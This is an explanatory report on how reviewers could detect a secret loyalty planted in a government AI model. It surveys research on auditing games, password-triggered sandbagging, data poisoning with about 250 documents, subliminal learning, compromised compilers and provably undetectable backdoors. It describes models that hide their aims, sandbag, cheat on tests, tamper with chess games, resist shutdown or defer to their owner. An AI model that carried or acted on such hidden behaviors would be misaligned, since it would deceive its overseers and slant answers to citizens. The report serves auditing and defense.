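In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that aim. They then gave it to four teams who did not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the aim. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only question the model failed, and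 most outside auditors work under that restriction.

The result supports giving reviewers the record, but it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show how much the data contributed. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with tools for chatting with the model, analyzing data and examining the model's internal workings. The agent succeeded 42 percent of the time, according to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*.

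Auditors who have the weights but don't know how a model was made can do badly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their real abilities in some tests unless a password was present. The team spent up to 160 working hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity, but classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three, which the opposing team had given odd habits, such as double negatives, to make them look suspicious. In a second round the auditors could also train the models, which exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

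This game tested for hidden ability instead of a hidden aim, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Marks and colleagues. It still shows how easily reviewers without training data could accuse an honest program. The opposing team's training files would probably have helped the auditors, because the two models with hidden ability must have learned from those files when to perform badly.

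Auditors do better when a model isn't trained to hide its aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and on two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent flagged all three sabotage models and neither harmless one. A minister who wanted a secretly loyal model would presumably have it trained to conceal the loyalty.

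### A larger test without the training data

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained all of them not to confess. One of the behaviors was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

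The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which gave the model many openings of raw text to continue. This measure is generous for an inquiry, which could not reasonably publish ten accusations in the hope that one was true. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the strictest training against confessing it. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

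None of these tools let the agent read the training data, but some of the most useful ones recovered traces of it. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Agents that only chatted with the model rarely noticed this behavior. Other agents had a tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, and the users it invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, these agents identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A reviewer with the record could search the training data for such examples instead of having to get the model to generate them.

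The agents sometimes missed a hidden behavior even when they had a clue. In another case, a model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool showed the agents that the model's internal activity was related to programming competitions, but they asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A reviewer could likewise read a poisoned document without recognizing its purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data, so other researchers could measure how much seeing it helps.

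### Questioning a loyal model and reading its data

The experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Auditors tried five ways of questioning models that were secretly loyal to a politician, including asking directly, writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, and having the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge.

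Auditors who didn't know who the principal was never found the loyalty with these tests, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. When they knew the principal but not the activating conditions, the best result was 17 percent, or 5 answers out of 30. Auditors who knew both did better, but under those conditions harmless models also gave answers that looked loyal. In one automated test, the smallest model gave such answers in 70 percent of conversations before loyalty training and in 40 percent afterwards.

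The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, read samples of the training data. It rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning):

| Share of poisoned conversations | Poisoned conversations to expect in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, truly poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 |
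| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

When auditors questioned the models trained on these three datasets, at most 3 percent of the answers revealed the loyalty, even if the auditors knew the principal. A reviewer with the data could have found a poisoned conversation by checking a few flagged ones. The instructions to Claude didn't mention politicians or loyalty, so a reviewer who knew the accusation might do better.

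However, the counts are very small. If one more of the monitor's flags in the third dataset had been correct, its precision there would have risen from a third to two thirds, and if one fewer had been correct, it would have fallen to zero. The monitor also probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations, since the three samples should have contained about 22 and it gave its top rating to 9. The poisoned conversations were also fairly conspicuous, because the assistant in them encouraged extreme acts.

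By a rough calculation, this kind of reading is practical for the fine-tuning data but not for the pretraining data. The monitor wrongly flagged 6 of about 278 harmless conversations, or roughly 2 percent. If it had the same error rates on the interior ministry's 50,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 1,000 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in a little over two weeks. In the 20 billion pretraining documents, it would flag about 400 million harmless ones.

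### Looking for 250 documents among 20 billion

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

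Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough for a trillion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Training a model to hold a secret loyalty may take far more data than training it to output gibberish. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, but the loyalty needed a file of about 60,000 conversations to activate in roughly 70 percent of suitable cases.

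If 250 documents were enough, random sampling would be a poor way to find them. A sample of one million documents is one in every 20,000 in the archive, so the chance that it contains at least one of the 250 is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 1.2%

Larger samples improve the odds, but they also produce more false alarms. The last column assumes that the reviewer uses a monitor that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless documents:

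| Documents sampled | Chance of including a poisoned one | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2% | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 12% | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 71% | 2 million |
| 240 million | 95% | 4.8 million |

If it took 60,000 poisoned documents to instill the loyalty, a sample of one million documents would contain three of them on average and at least one 95 percent of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognize any poisoned document among 20,000 false alarms.

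#### How accurate a filter has to be

Filters that remove poisoned text before training have the same problem of scale. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to submit 250,000. At 1,150 tokens per document, this is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 percent of the training data. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, which would raise the share to 0.00042 percent. Either amount could easily go unnoticed in that much data.

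The calculation assumes that the filter never removes harmless text. Real filters do, and Banerjee and Aarne say that many filters that work well in experiments become impractical on large datasets because they discard too much good data. Such errors matter less to a reviewer, who loses only reading time, than to a developer, who ends up with a worse model. The reviewer can therefore use a stricter filter than the developer. But even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless document in 1,000, she would have 20 million to examine.

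The filter's rejects may be easier to search than the training data. If an outside attacker had to submit 250,000 documents to get 250 past the filter, the other 249,750 would be among the rejects, provided the program kept them. By finding a few of those, the reviewer would learn what to look for in the data that got through. An official in the program could avoid leaving this evidence by adding 250 documents after the filter had run, but a reviewer with a complete record could search for documents that have no filtering entry.

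### Searching for a named principal

The reviewer in the example starts with a name, unlike the auditors in most of these games. Banerjee and Aarne think finding the data behind a known bad behavior is easier than filtering out every kind of poison, but they still list it as an open problem.

Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions the former interior minister. A text search would reduce the archive from 20 billion documents to 2 million. If all 250 poisoned documents name the minister, they make up one in 8,000 of the results, compared with one in 80 million of the full archive. The reviewer can then use the record of where each document came from. If 40,000 of the 2 million came from government servers, and all the poisoned ones are among them, the proportion rises to one in 160. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless documents would leave her about 800 of them to read.

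Most documents that praise a minister are innocent, so a reviewer searching the training data for signs of loyalty to the interior minister needs a comparison. She could run the same searches for the finance and foreign ministers and check whether the interior minister's coverage differs in source, repetition or date of arrival. A reviewer who questions the model also needs a comparison. In one test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who already knew whom the model was loyal to and what conditions activated that loyalty found signs of it in 18 percent of answers. When they substituted each of four other people for the real one, they found such signs in 4 to 8 percent.

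Having a name also saves a lot of testing. An auditor without one could try every plausible principal under every plausible condition. With 30 cabinet members, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 30,000 conversations. The reviewer, who has the interior minister's name, would need 1,000, plus another 1,000 for each politician she used as a control.

A text search fails if the poisoned documents don't name the minister, and some poisoning methods use data that looks entirely innocent. In these cases, the reviewer can start from the model's behavior.

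### Using checkpoints to date a behavior

If the reviewer can bring out the favoritism in the finished model, she can find the segment of the training run where it began in about ten tests, by repeatedly halving the part of the run she has to search. This works only if the behavior persisted once the model had learned it.

A reviewer has to ask each checkpoint she tests more than one question. If the behavior shows up in 17 percent of conversations, she needs 25 conversations per checkpoint for a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once, or about 250 for the whole search. She also has to repeat the questions with other politicians' names, because a harmless checkpoint may occasionally give an answer that looks loyal.

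Early checkpoints are harder to test because a model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish for their main experiments partly because they could measure it during pretraining, while many other backdoors become measurable only after fine-tuning. The reviewer may therefore have to briefly fine-tune each checkpoint on the same examples, none of which mention the minister, before she questions it.

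Their experiments also show that the date a behavior began can mislead reviewers. They scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data, and the backdoors began to work only after the models had seen enough of these documents. If an official spread 250 documents evenly over the example's run, every fourth segment would contain one. The search would find when the behavior began, but most of the documents responsible would be in earlier segments. Dating the behavior works much better if the documents were added together, as they would be in a short fine-tuning job.

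A behavior can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training one set of backdoored models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors slowly weakened. In the example, 1,700 steps would cover 17 checkpoints. If a behavior appeared, faded and returned, the ten-test search would still find a point where it appeared, but possibly not the first. Testing every tenth checkpoint would take 100 tests and show more of the behavior's history.

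Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers run automated tests at every checkpoint and keep signed records of the results. If the program had done this, the reviewer could see at once when the model's answers about politicians began to change. But the old tests would not have included a secret trigger, so she would still need the checkpoints to try new questions.

Checkpoints can help even when the reviewer can't bring out the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier work by Julian Minder and others, in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that only questioned the model. The reviewer could compare the checkpoints from before and after a suspicious stage of training in the same way. If the program described that stage as practice in summarizing reports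 but the comparison pointed to cabinet politics, she would know which data to read first.

### Tracing a behavior to its documents

Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a given output. One approach uses gradients, the lists of adjustments that training calculates for the weights:

1. The reviewer takes an answer in which the model favors the minister and calculates the adjustments that would make this answer more likely.
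2. She calculates the adjustments that each training document would have caused at a checkpoint from that stage of the run.
3. She ranks the documents by how closely their adjustments match those for the answer, and reads the ones at the top.

The second step takes at least as much computing as training on the same documents. This would take the original cluster about 100 days for the whole archive but about 2.4 hours for the 20 million documents in one segment, so it makes sense to date the behavior first. Banerjee and Aarne consider such methods underdeveloped and say that tracing a bias to specific examples among trillions of tokens is difficult. A high rank is therefore a reason to read a document, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the behavior.

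With a complete record, the reviewer can test a suspected cause directly. Suppose she has dated the favoritism to segment 421 and found 250 suspicious articles there. She can load the checkpoint from the start of the segment and train on the segment's data without the articles. As a control, she can repeat the segment with the articles left in and 250 other documents taken out. If the favoritism appears only when the articles are present, she has strong evidence that they caused it. She needs the original data, code, settings and checkpoint, but the new weights don't have to match the recorded ones exactly, because she is comparing behavior.

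The same experiment takes much less compute for fine-tuning. In the example, one pass over 50,000 fine-tuning examples takes about 120 chip-hours. If the data came from 20 suppliers, the reviewer could repeat the job 20 times, leaving out a different supplier each time, for about 2,400 chip-hours, or half a day on 200 GPUs. If the favoritism disappears only when she leaves out the interior ministry's files, she can read those files first and ask the officials who signed them where the files came from. But if several suppliers each provided enough poisoned examples to cause the favoritism, leaving out one supplier at a time would change nothing, and she would have to leave them out in groups.

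## Hidden behaviors that a true record may not reveal

Suppose the reviewer has finished searching the national model's record and found nothing. The hashes match, the inspectors have accounted for every run, the repeated segments lead to the recorded checkpoints, and no document she has read looks like an attempt to favor the former interior minister. His lawyers can now make a tempting argument:

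1. The record is unaltered.
2. The record is complete.
3. The record matches the weights in service.
4. Reviewers examined the record and found nothing suspicious.
5. Therefore the model has no hidden behavior.

The reviewer can accept the first three points and still reject the conclusion, which follows only if whatever puts a hidden behavior into a model also looks suspicious to someone who reads the record. Researchers have found harmless-looking training data that changes a model in ways someone reading the data would not expect, and ways to tamper with a model without touching its training data.

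### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
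3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names the cat. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists. The student chose the cat 3 percent of the time when they trained all of its weights, and 87 percent of the time when they trained only a very small adapter. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training passed on the preference strongly. The same data can therefore have little effect under some training settings and a strong effect under others, so a reviewer can't judge a dataset without knowing how the program used it.

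Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a by-product of adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The later experiments contradict this, but Nief and colleagues also found that the trait in their tests depended on the system prompt. They gave a student model a preference for wolves by fine-tuning it with a particular system prompt in place. With the same prompt, 97.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, 13 percent did, close to the 8.9 percent of the untrained model. A reviewer who tested the national model without the ministry's usual system prompt could miss a trait that appears in daily use.

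#### The need for a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In their explanation, teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights slightly. When the student learns to imitate the teacher, even on an unrelated task, its weights tend to move in the same direction. A student with different starting weights would not be expected to move that way.

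Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small language models with 160 million parameters. They varied whether teacher and student had the same starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in the same order. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how often a student favored the target animal more than every control did:

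| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points. A shared base is thus not necessary, but with number lists it makes the effect far stronger. Many state programs would have a teacher and student with the same base anyway, because their developers would build each version on that base and use last year's version to generate training data for this year's.

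The condition gives less protection in another common training method, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probability for each possible next token, which the student learns to match. Tang and colleagues removed the target animal and related words from the text, and the student still acquired the teacher's preference. Teacher-student pairs with the same starting weights did not consistently transfer the preference better than other pairs.

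A log that held only the text from such training would contain nothing the teacher had produced. The program also has to log the teacher's probabilities, or keep the teacher's weights so that a reviewer can recompute them. Storing the 32 most likely tokens at each position, at 6 bytes each, would take about 10 gigabytes for 50 million tokens of fine-tuning text, so storage space is not a good reason to leave the probabilities out.

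#### Traits more serious than a favorite animal

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass a backdoor from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student from the same base model on number lists the teacher had produced. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, although the lists contained no names and no French. In a separate test, a student that learned from number lists to cheat at chess tried to tamper with the game in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

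Dubiński and colleagues cite secret loyalties as one reason for concern, but they tested simpler stand-ins because a loyalty is hard to measure. Their student models always fell short of the teacher. It is still unknown whether a loyalty to a politician could pass through unrelated data strongly enough to matter.

#### What the record can still show

A reviewer who reads only the training data cannot detect subliminal learning. In the original experiment, the teacher model's trait came from one line of plain English in its system prompt. A complete record includes that line and a hash of the teacher's weights. Suppose last year's version of the national model wrote 50,000 answers about tax forms to fine-tune this year's version. A search of those answers for the minister's name might return nothing, but a search of the prompts used to generate them could find an instruction to admire him.

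If the teacher acquired the trait in its own training, its prompts will look innocent too. The reviewer can then run a comparison like the one Tang and colleagues used. She has an earlier, trusted version of the model answer the same 50,000 questions, fine-tunes one copy on each set of answers, and compares how the two copies treat the minister. The fine-tuning takes little compute, but it is hard to find an earlier version she can trust.

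In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a form of data poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of the data and the trained model. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and AI judges can often see faint traces of the planted preference in such data, so reading the data can sometimes help detect the poisoning.

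### Harmless examples with an unexpected lesson

A dataset can also teach a model something that none of its examples contain, so reviewing the examples one at a time would not reveal it. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds made it behave as if it were the 19th century. They also found that fine-tuning on a set of individually harmless facts about Hitler could lead a model to take on his persona.

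One proposed explanation is that the model settles on the kind of speaker who would give all of those answers, then behaves like that speaker on other subjects. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced a similar effect without any training. They put biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its score for good conduct on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. A ministry's retrieval database, which adds passages to each request, might therefore change a model's conduct even if every passage were true and every training record clean.

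The poisoned conversations that a monitor caught in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* openly encouraged extreme acts. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied data without such signs. They assembled 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary fine-tuning data but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers then tried to predict a behavior from the data. On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, they were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A leading AI model was right in 86 percent.

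The reviewer already has a particular accusation in mind, which makes her task easier than this test in one respect, but it is also harder because her archive is far larger and she doesn't know which part of it, if any, had a side effect. The results suggest that she should have AI models read the fine-tuning data alongside her experts. These models need to come from outside the program, in case the program's own models share the loyalty.

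Developers have caused such side effects by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, made only after deployment, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of the next version.

#### Testing data by its effects

Problems with such data show up in the trained model, so a reviewer can test a dataset by training on it. She fine-tunes a separate copy of a clean model on each logged dataset, then asks each copy about the minister and several other politicians.

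*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on medical questions also changed how often models gave unsafe answers about home repairs. The relation between the rates of unsafe answers on the two topics was nearly the same for models of different sizes and families. If that holds for political favoritism, which the experiments did not cover, a program could measure a side effect in a small model and estimate it for a large one with less compute. Someone would still have to think of testing for that side effect, and a person testing a list of bird names would have little reason to check whether the model answered as if it were in another century.

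### Traits from an older model without a record

A national model's record can be complete and still not show how an older model that wrote some of its training data was trained. If the ministry trained the older model before it kept logs, auditors can trace that data only as far as the older model's weights.

Questioning the older model, or teacher, is a poor substitute for checking its training record. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears by fine-tuning them on documents that described bears as people's favorite animal. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of the preference to the student. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but also made it transfer less. A reviewer who measured only how strongly each teacher favored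 bears would have misjudged which one was more likely to influence a student.

She also can't dismiss an ancestor just because it is small or outdated. When Tang and colleagues had students match a teacher's probabilities, the 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger model they tested in the same family, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

An older model can also influence a newer one without writing any of its training data, because developers use models to filter text, rate answers and choose between examples. Feng and colleagues studied a method in which a teacher with a hidden preference picks examples from an existing dataset, and the student acquires the preference from the selection. Honest people might have written every example, so a reviewer needs to see the rejected examples as well as the chosen ones.

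The program therefore has to log the models that filter or rate data as well as those that write it. If an older model has no training record, the program can replace the data. For example, if an undocumented model wrote 10,000 of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, a documented model with a different base could write new ones, and repeating the fine-tuning would cost little. But if the undocumented model wrote a tenth of the pretraining data (2 trillion tokens), replacing its work would mean training the national model again from the start. To keep this option, a program has to document its models before it lets them write pretraining data.

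### Clean source code and a compromised compiler

Training code has an ancestry too, because the compilers that translate it are themselves programs that an earlier compiler translated. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how someone could exploit this:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
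2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker translates this source code once and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

From then on, every new login program accepts the secret password, and each new version of the compiler inherits the trick from the version that compiled it. Reading all the source code would not reveal this, because the source code of both programs is clean.

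A compiler altered in this way could make the national model's training software swap a few documents before they reach the chips. The record would contain clean data, clean source code and the correct hash of the compiler. If a reviewer repeated the run with the same compiler, the same swap would happen again and the weights would match bit for bit, which would wrongly suggest that nothing had been tampered with. The record would contain the cause, but only as machine instructions inside the compiler, which nobody had thought to examine.

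#### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling in 2005. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from an independent source:

1. The reviewer uses the independent compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code says, although its machine instructions will probably differ from the suspect's.
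2. She uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. She compares the second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with and was made from the same source code by the same process, the two files should be identical. If they differ, either someone tampered with the compiler or the reviewer hasn't reproduced the original conditions exactly. The independent compiler can have flaws, as long as it contains no trick that affects this translation. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways and guess in advance which second compiler the reviewer would choose.

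The method shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to read that code. It also requires access to the source code, and chipmakers keep some of their AI chip software secret. For those tools, the reviewer can apply the same idea to training by repeating selected steps on hardware from different makers, with different compilers. This works only if the training software gives identical results on different chips, as Gensyn's does. If every run of a step produces the recorded hash, no single maker's compiler can have altered that step, but the reviewer learns nothing about the steps she didn't repeat.

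### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

A theorem from 2022 shows that some hidden behaviors can escape even a skilled and patient expert who has the full data and weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, considers a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no feasible computation can distinguish a model that has it from a clean one noticeably better than guessing.

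Their first result applies to any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who query the model without looking inside it. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Only the holder of the private key can produce such an input, so a tester has no better chance of finding the backdoor than of forging a signature. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A reviewer with the complete record could see the added component.

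The second result is more troubling for her because it holds even when the tester has all the weights and all the training data. It covers certain simple models in which the developer draws a large set of random numbers at the start and leaves them fixed, while training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by making a small change to an input, but the numbers look ordinarily random to everyone else. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training data or the training procedure.

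This result depends on the assumption that no efficient method exists for solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this, but nobody has proved it. A similar result for small networks with one hidden layer depends on a different unproven assumption.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The proof does not show that a pattern in the starting numbers would survive the training of a large language model, which adjusts all the weights over many thousands of steps. The backdoor in the proof also only changes a classifier's answer, which is much simpler than making a model recognize opportunities to help a minister. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone could put an undetectable loyalty into the national model, or that the backdoors people actually build are undetectable.

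It is a counterexample to the lawyers' general claim, because it describes models with backdoors that no feasible examination would reveal, even when the data, code and weights are all available. For the national model, the reviewer can report only that nobody has proved such a backdoor possible or impossible.

#### Random numbers that nobody chose

The second attack depends on the developer's freedom to pick the random numbers. A program can remove that freedom by computing its seed from hashes of the training data, as Choi and colleagues propose, or by taking it from a public lottery held after the program has committed to its data and code. The reviewer then runs a standard generator on the seed and checks that it produces the recorded starting numbers, so an official could no longer swap in numbers that contain a pattern.

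The rule from Choi and colleagues still lets the developer choose among about four billion seeds, but that is far too few for a useful pattern to turn up by chance. The rule has to cover every random number in the run, including those that software draws during fine-tuning, or the attacker will use one that it leaves out. It also has to be in force before training, because a reviewer who finds an arbitrary seed in the log three years later can confirm that the starting numbers came from it but can't tell whether anyone chose it for a purpose.

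### A loyalty in approved instructions

Officials may not need to hide anything from the record. Suppose the program's head signs a guideline telling raters to prefer answers that "protect confidence in the interior minister". Two authorized people approve it, the program logs it, and the raters follow it. A reviewer looking for tampering will find that every change had an author and a valid approval, because the people she suspects were entitled to approve the guideline.

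Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The guideline is authorized, but it is still secret if the ministries that use the model and the parliament that oversees it don't know about it. In this case the record is the best possible evidence, because it contains the instruction in the officials' own words, with their signatures and the date, so they can't blame a contractor or a quirk of the training.

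To use that evidence, she has to read each instruction and compare what it requires with the law and with what the program told the public, as well as check whether it was approved. This is far less work than searching the training data, since even several hundred pages of guidelines take only a few days to read.

Some of what she finds will be legitimate. A tax office may reasonably want its assistant to follow the office's own reading of the tax code, and an elected government may want its model to explain official policy accurately. She can ask whether an instruction serves an office or a person. A model that explains the interior ministry's policy should switch to the new policy when a new minister takes over. If it keeps defending the former minister, the instruction served him personally. She should also ask who knew about the instruction, because one that the government had published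 could be bad policy but would not be a hidden behavior.

### A behavior that nobody intended

A model can also come to favor someone by accident. xAI said this happened when Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views in July 2025, and attributed the behavior to the model's knowledge of its own origin. If that is right, Grok learned the behavior from true statements that xAI made Grok and that Musk owns xAI. A perfect record of its training would contain many such statements, but no poisoned document and no instruction to defer to Musk.

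The same thing could happen in the example if news reports in the training data said that the interior ministry runs the national AI program. A model that learned this might start treating the minister's speeches as a guide to what it should say. By the usual definition this would not be a secret loyalty, since nobody put it there on purpose, but the effect on a citizen who receives slanted answers would be the same.

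*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) suggests that unintended behavior is common. It searched seven models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for habits that models pick up in training and then use in the wrong context. It found some in every model, such as refusals and rebuttals that the request did not call for.

An official who planted a loyalty would claim it was an accident, and a search of the record that found nothing would support him. The reviewer can partly test this claim. If the favoritism comes from the model's belief about who made it, telling the model in its system prompt that the finance ministry made it should shift the favoritism to the finance minister, or at least weaken it. If the model keeps favoring the interior minister whatever it is told about its origin, that explanation looks doubtful. This result wouldn't prove intent, because the model might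 have picked up the preference from ordinary news coverage or might not believe the prompt.

The record may be more useful for showing what happened after training. If the program logged its tests, the reviewer can find out when staff first saw the favoritism and whom they told. If an engineer reported it in the first spring and nobody corrected the model or warned the ministries for the next two years, that would be evidence of concealment, even if the favoritism began by accident.

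## Who keeps the record when the state is the suspect

An engineer's early report of favoritism helps the inquiry only if it still exists when the reviewer arrives. The officials it incriminates may control the archive, and they have a strong reason to delete its contents. The reviewer's access to the national model's record therefore depends on who else held parts of it.

### What an outsider has to hold

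Every check on a training record compares two things, such as a file with its hash, or the result of rerunning a training segment with the next checkpoint. A suspect who supplies both can make them match. Someone outside the record-keeper's control therefore has to supply at least one, and that person can hold a top hash, a copy or a key.

Log witnesses, newspapers and even foreign governments can keep a top hash, but a hash can't be used to restore a missing file. A copy preserves the content, but if it differs from the ministry's version, an investigator needs a top hash from the time to establish which one is authentic. Keys determine who can read a copy and who can sign. An official who obtains the witnesses' signing keys can countersign a rewritten log, and one who can sign for the chipmaker can fake an attestation.

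Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping several copies of the training data in different geographic locations and rehashing them periodically. This protects against a fire or a hacker who breaks into one site, but not against an order from the person in charge of all the sites.

### An order to delete the fine-tuning data

Suppose the government in the example loses an election and has eight weeks left in office. The head of the AI program, whom the interior minister appointed, orders the ministry's 50,000 fine-tuning examples deleted, including the 250 that are poisoned. He cites a routine rule about data the program no longer needs. At 1,000 tokens each, the examples take up about 200 megabytes, so deleting them takes seconds.

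#### One agency

If the program office holds the data, the backups, the log and the signing key, its head can falsify the record with the help of only one administrator. The administrator wipes the files, rebuilds the log with a harmless dataset in their place and signs the new top hash. The reviewer might still expose the substitution by repeating the fine-tuning, if the program made it exactly repeatable, but she could not recover the deleted training examples.

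Access rules would not stop the program head. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders at AI companies can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need.

#### Several agencies under one executive

Suppose the national archive, the cybersecurity agency and the justice ministry each hold a copy of the record and the latest top hash. The program head can't give orders to any of them, so to falsify the record he has to persuade all three, and any one can refuse or report him. This stops a minister who acts alone, but not a head of government who can replace the leaders of the program and all three offices.

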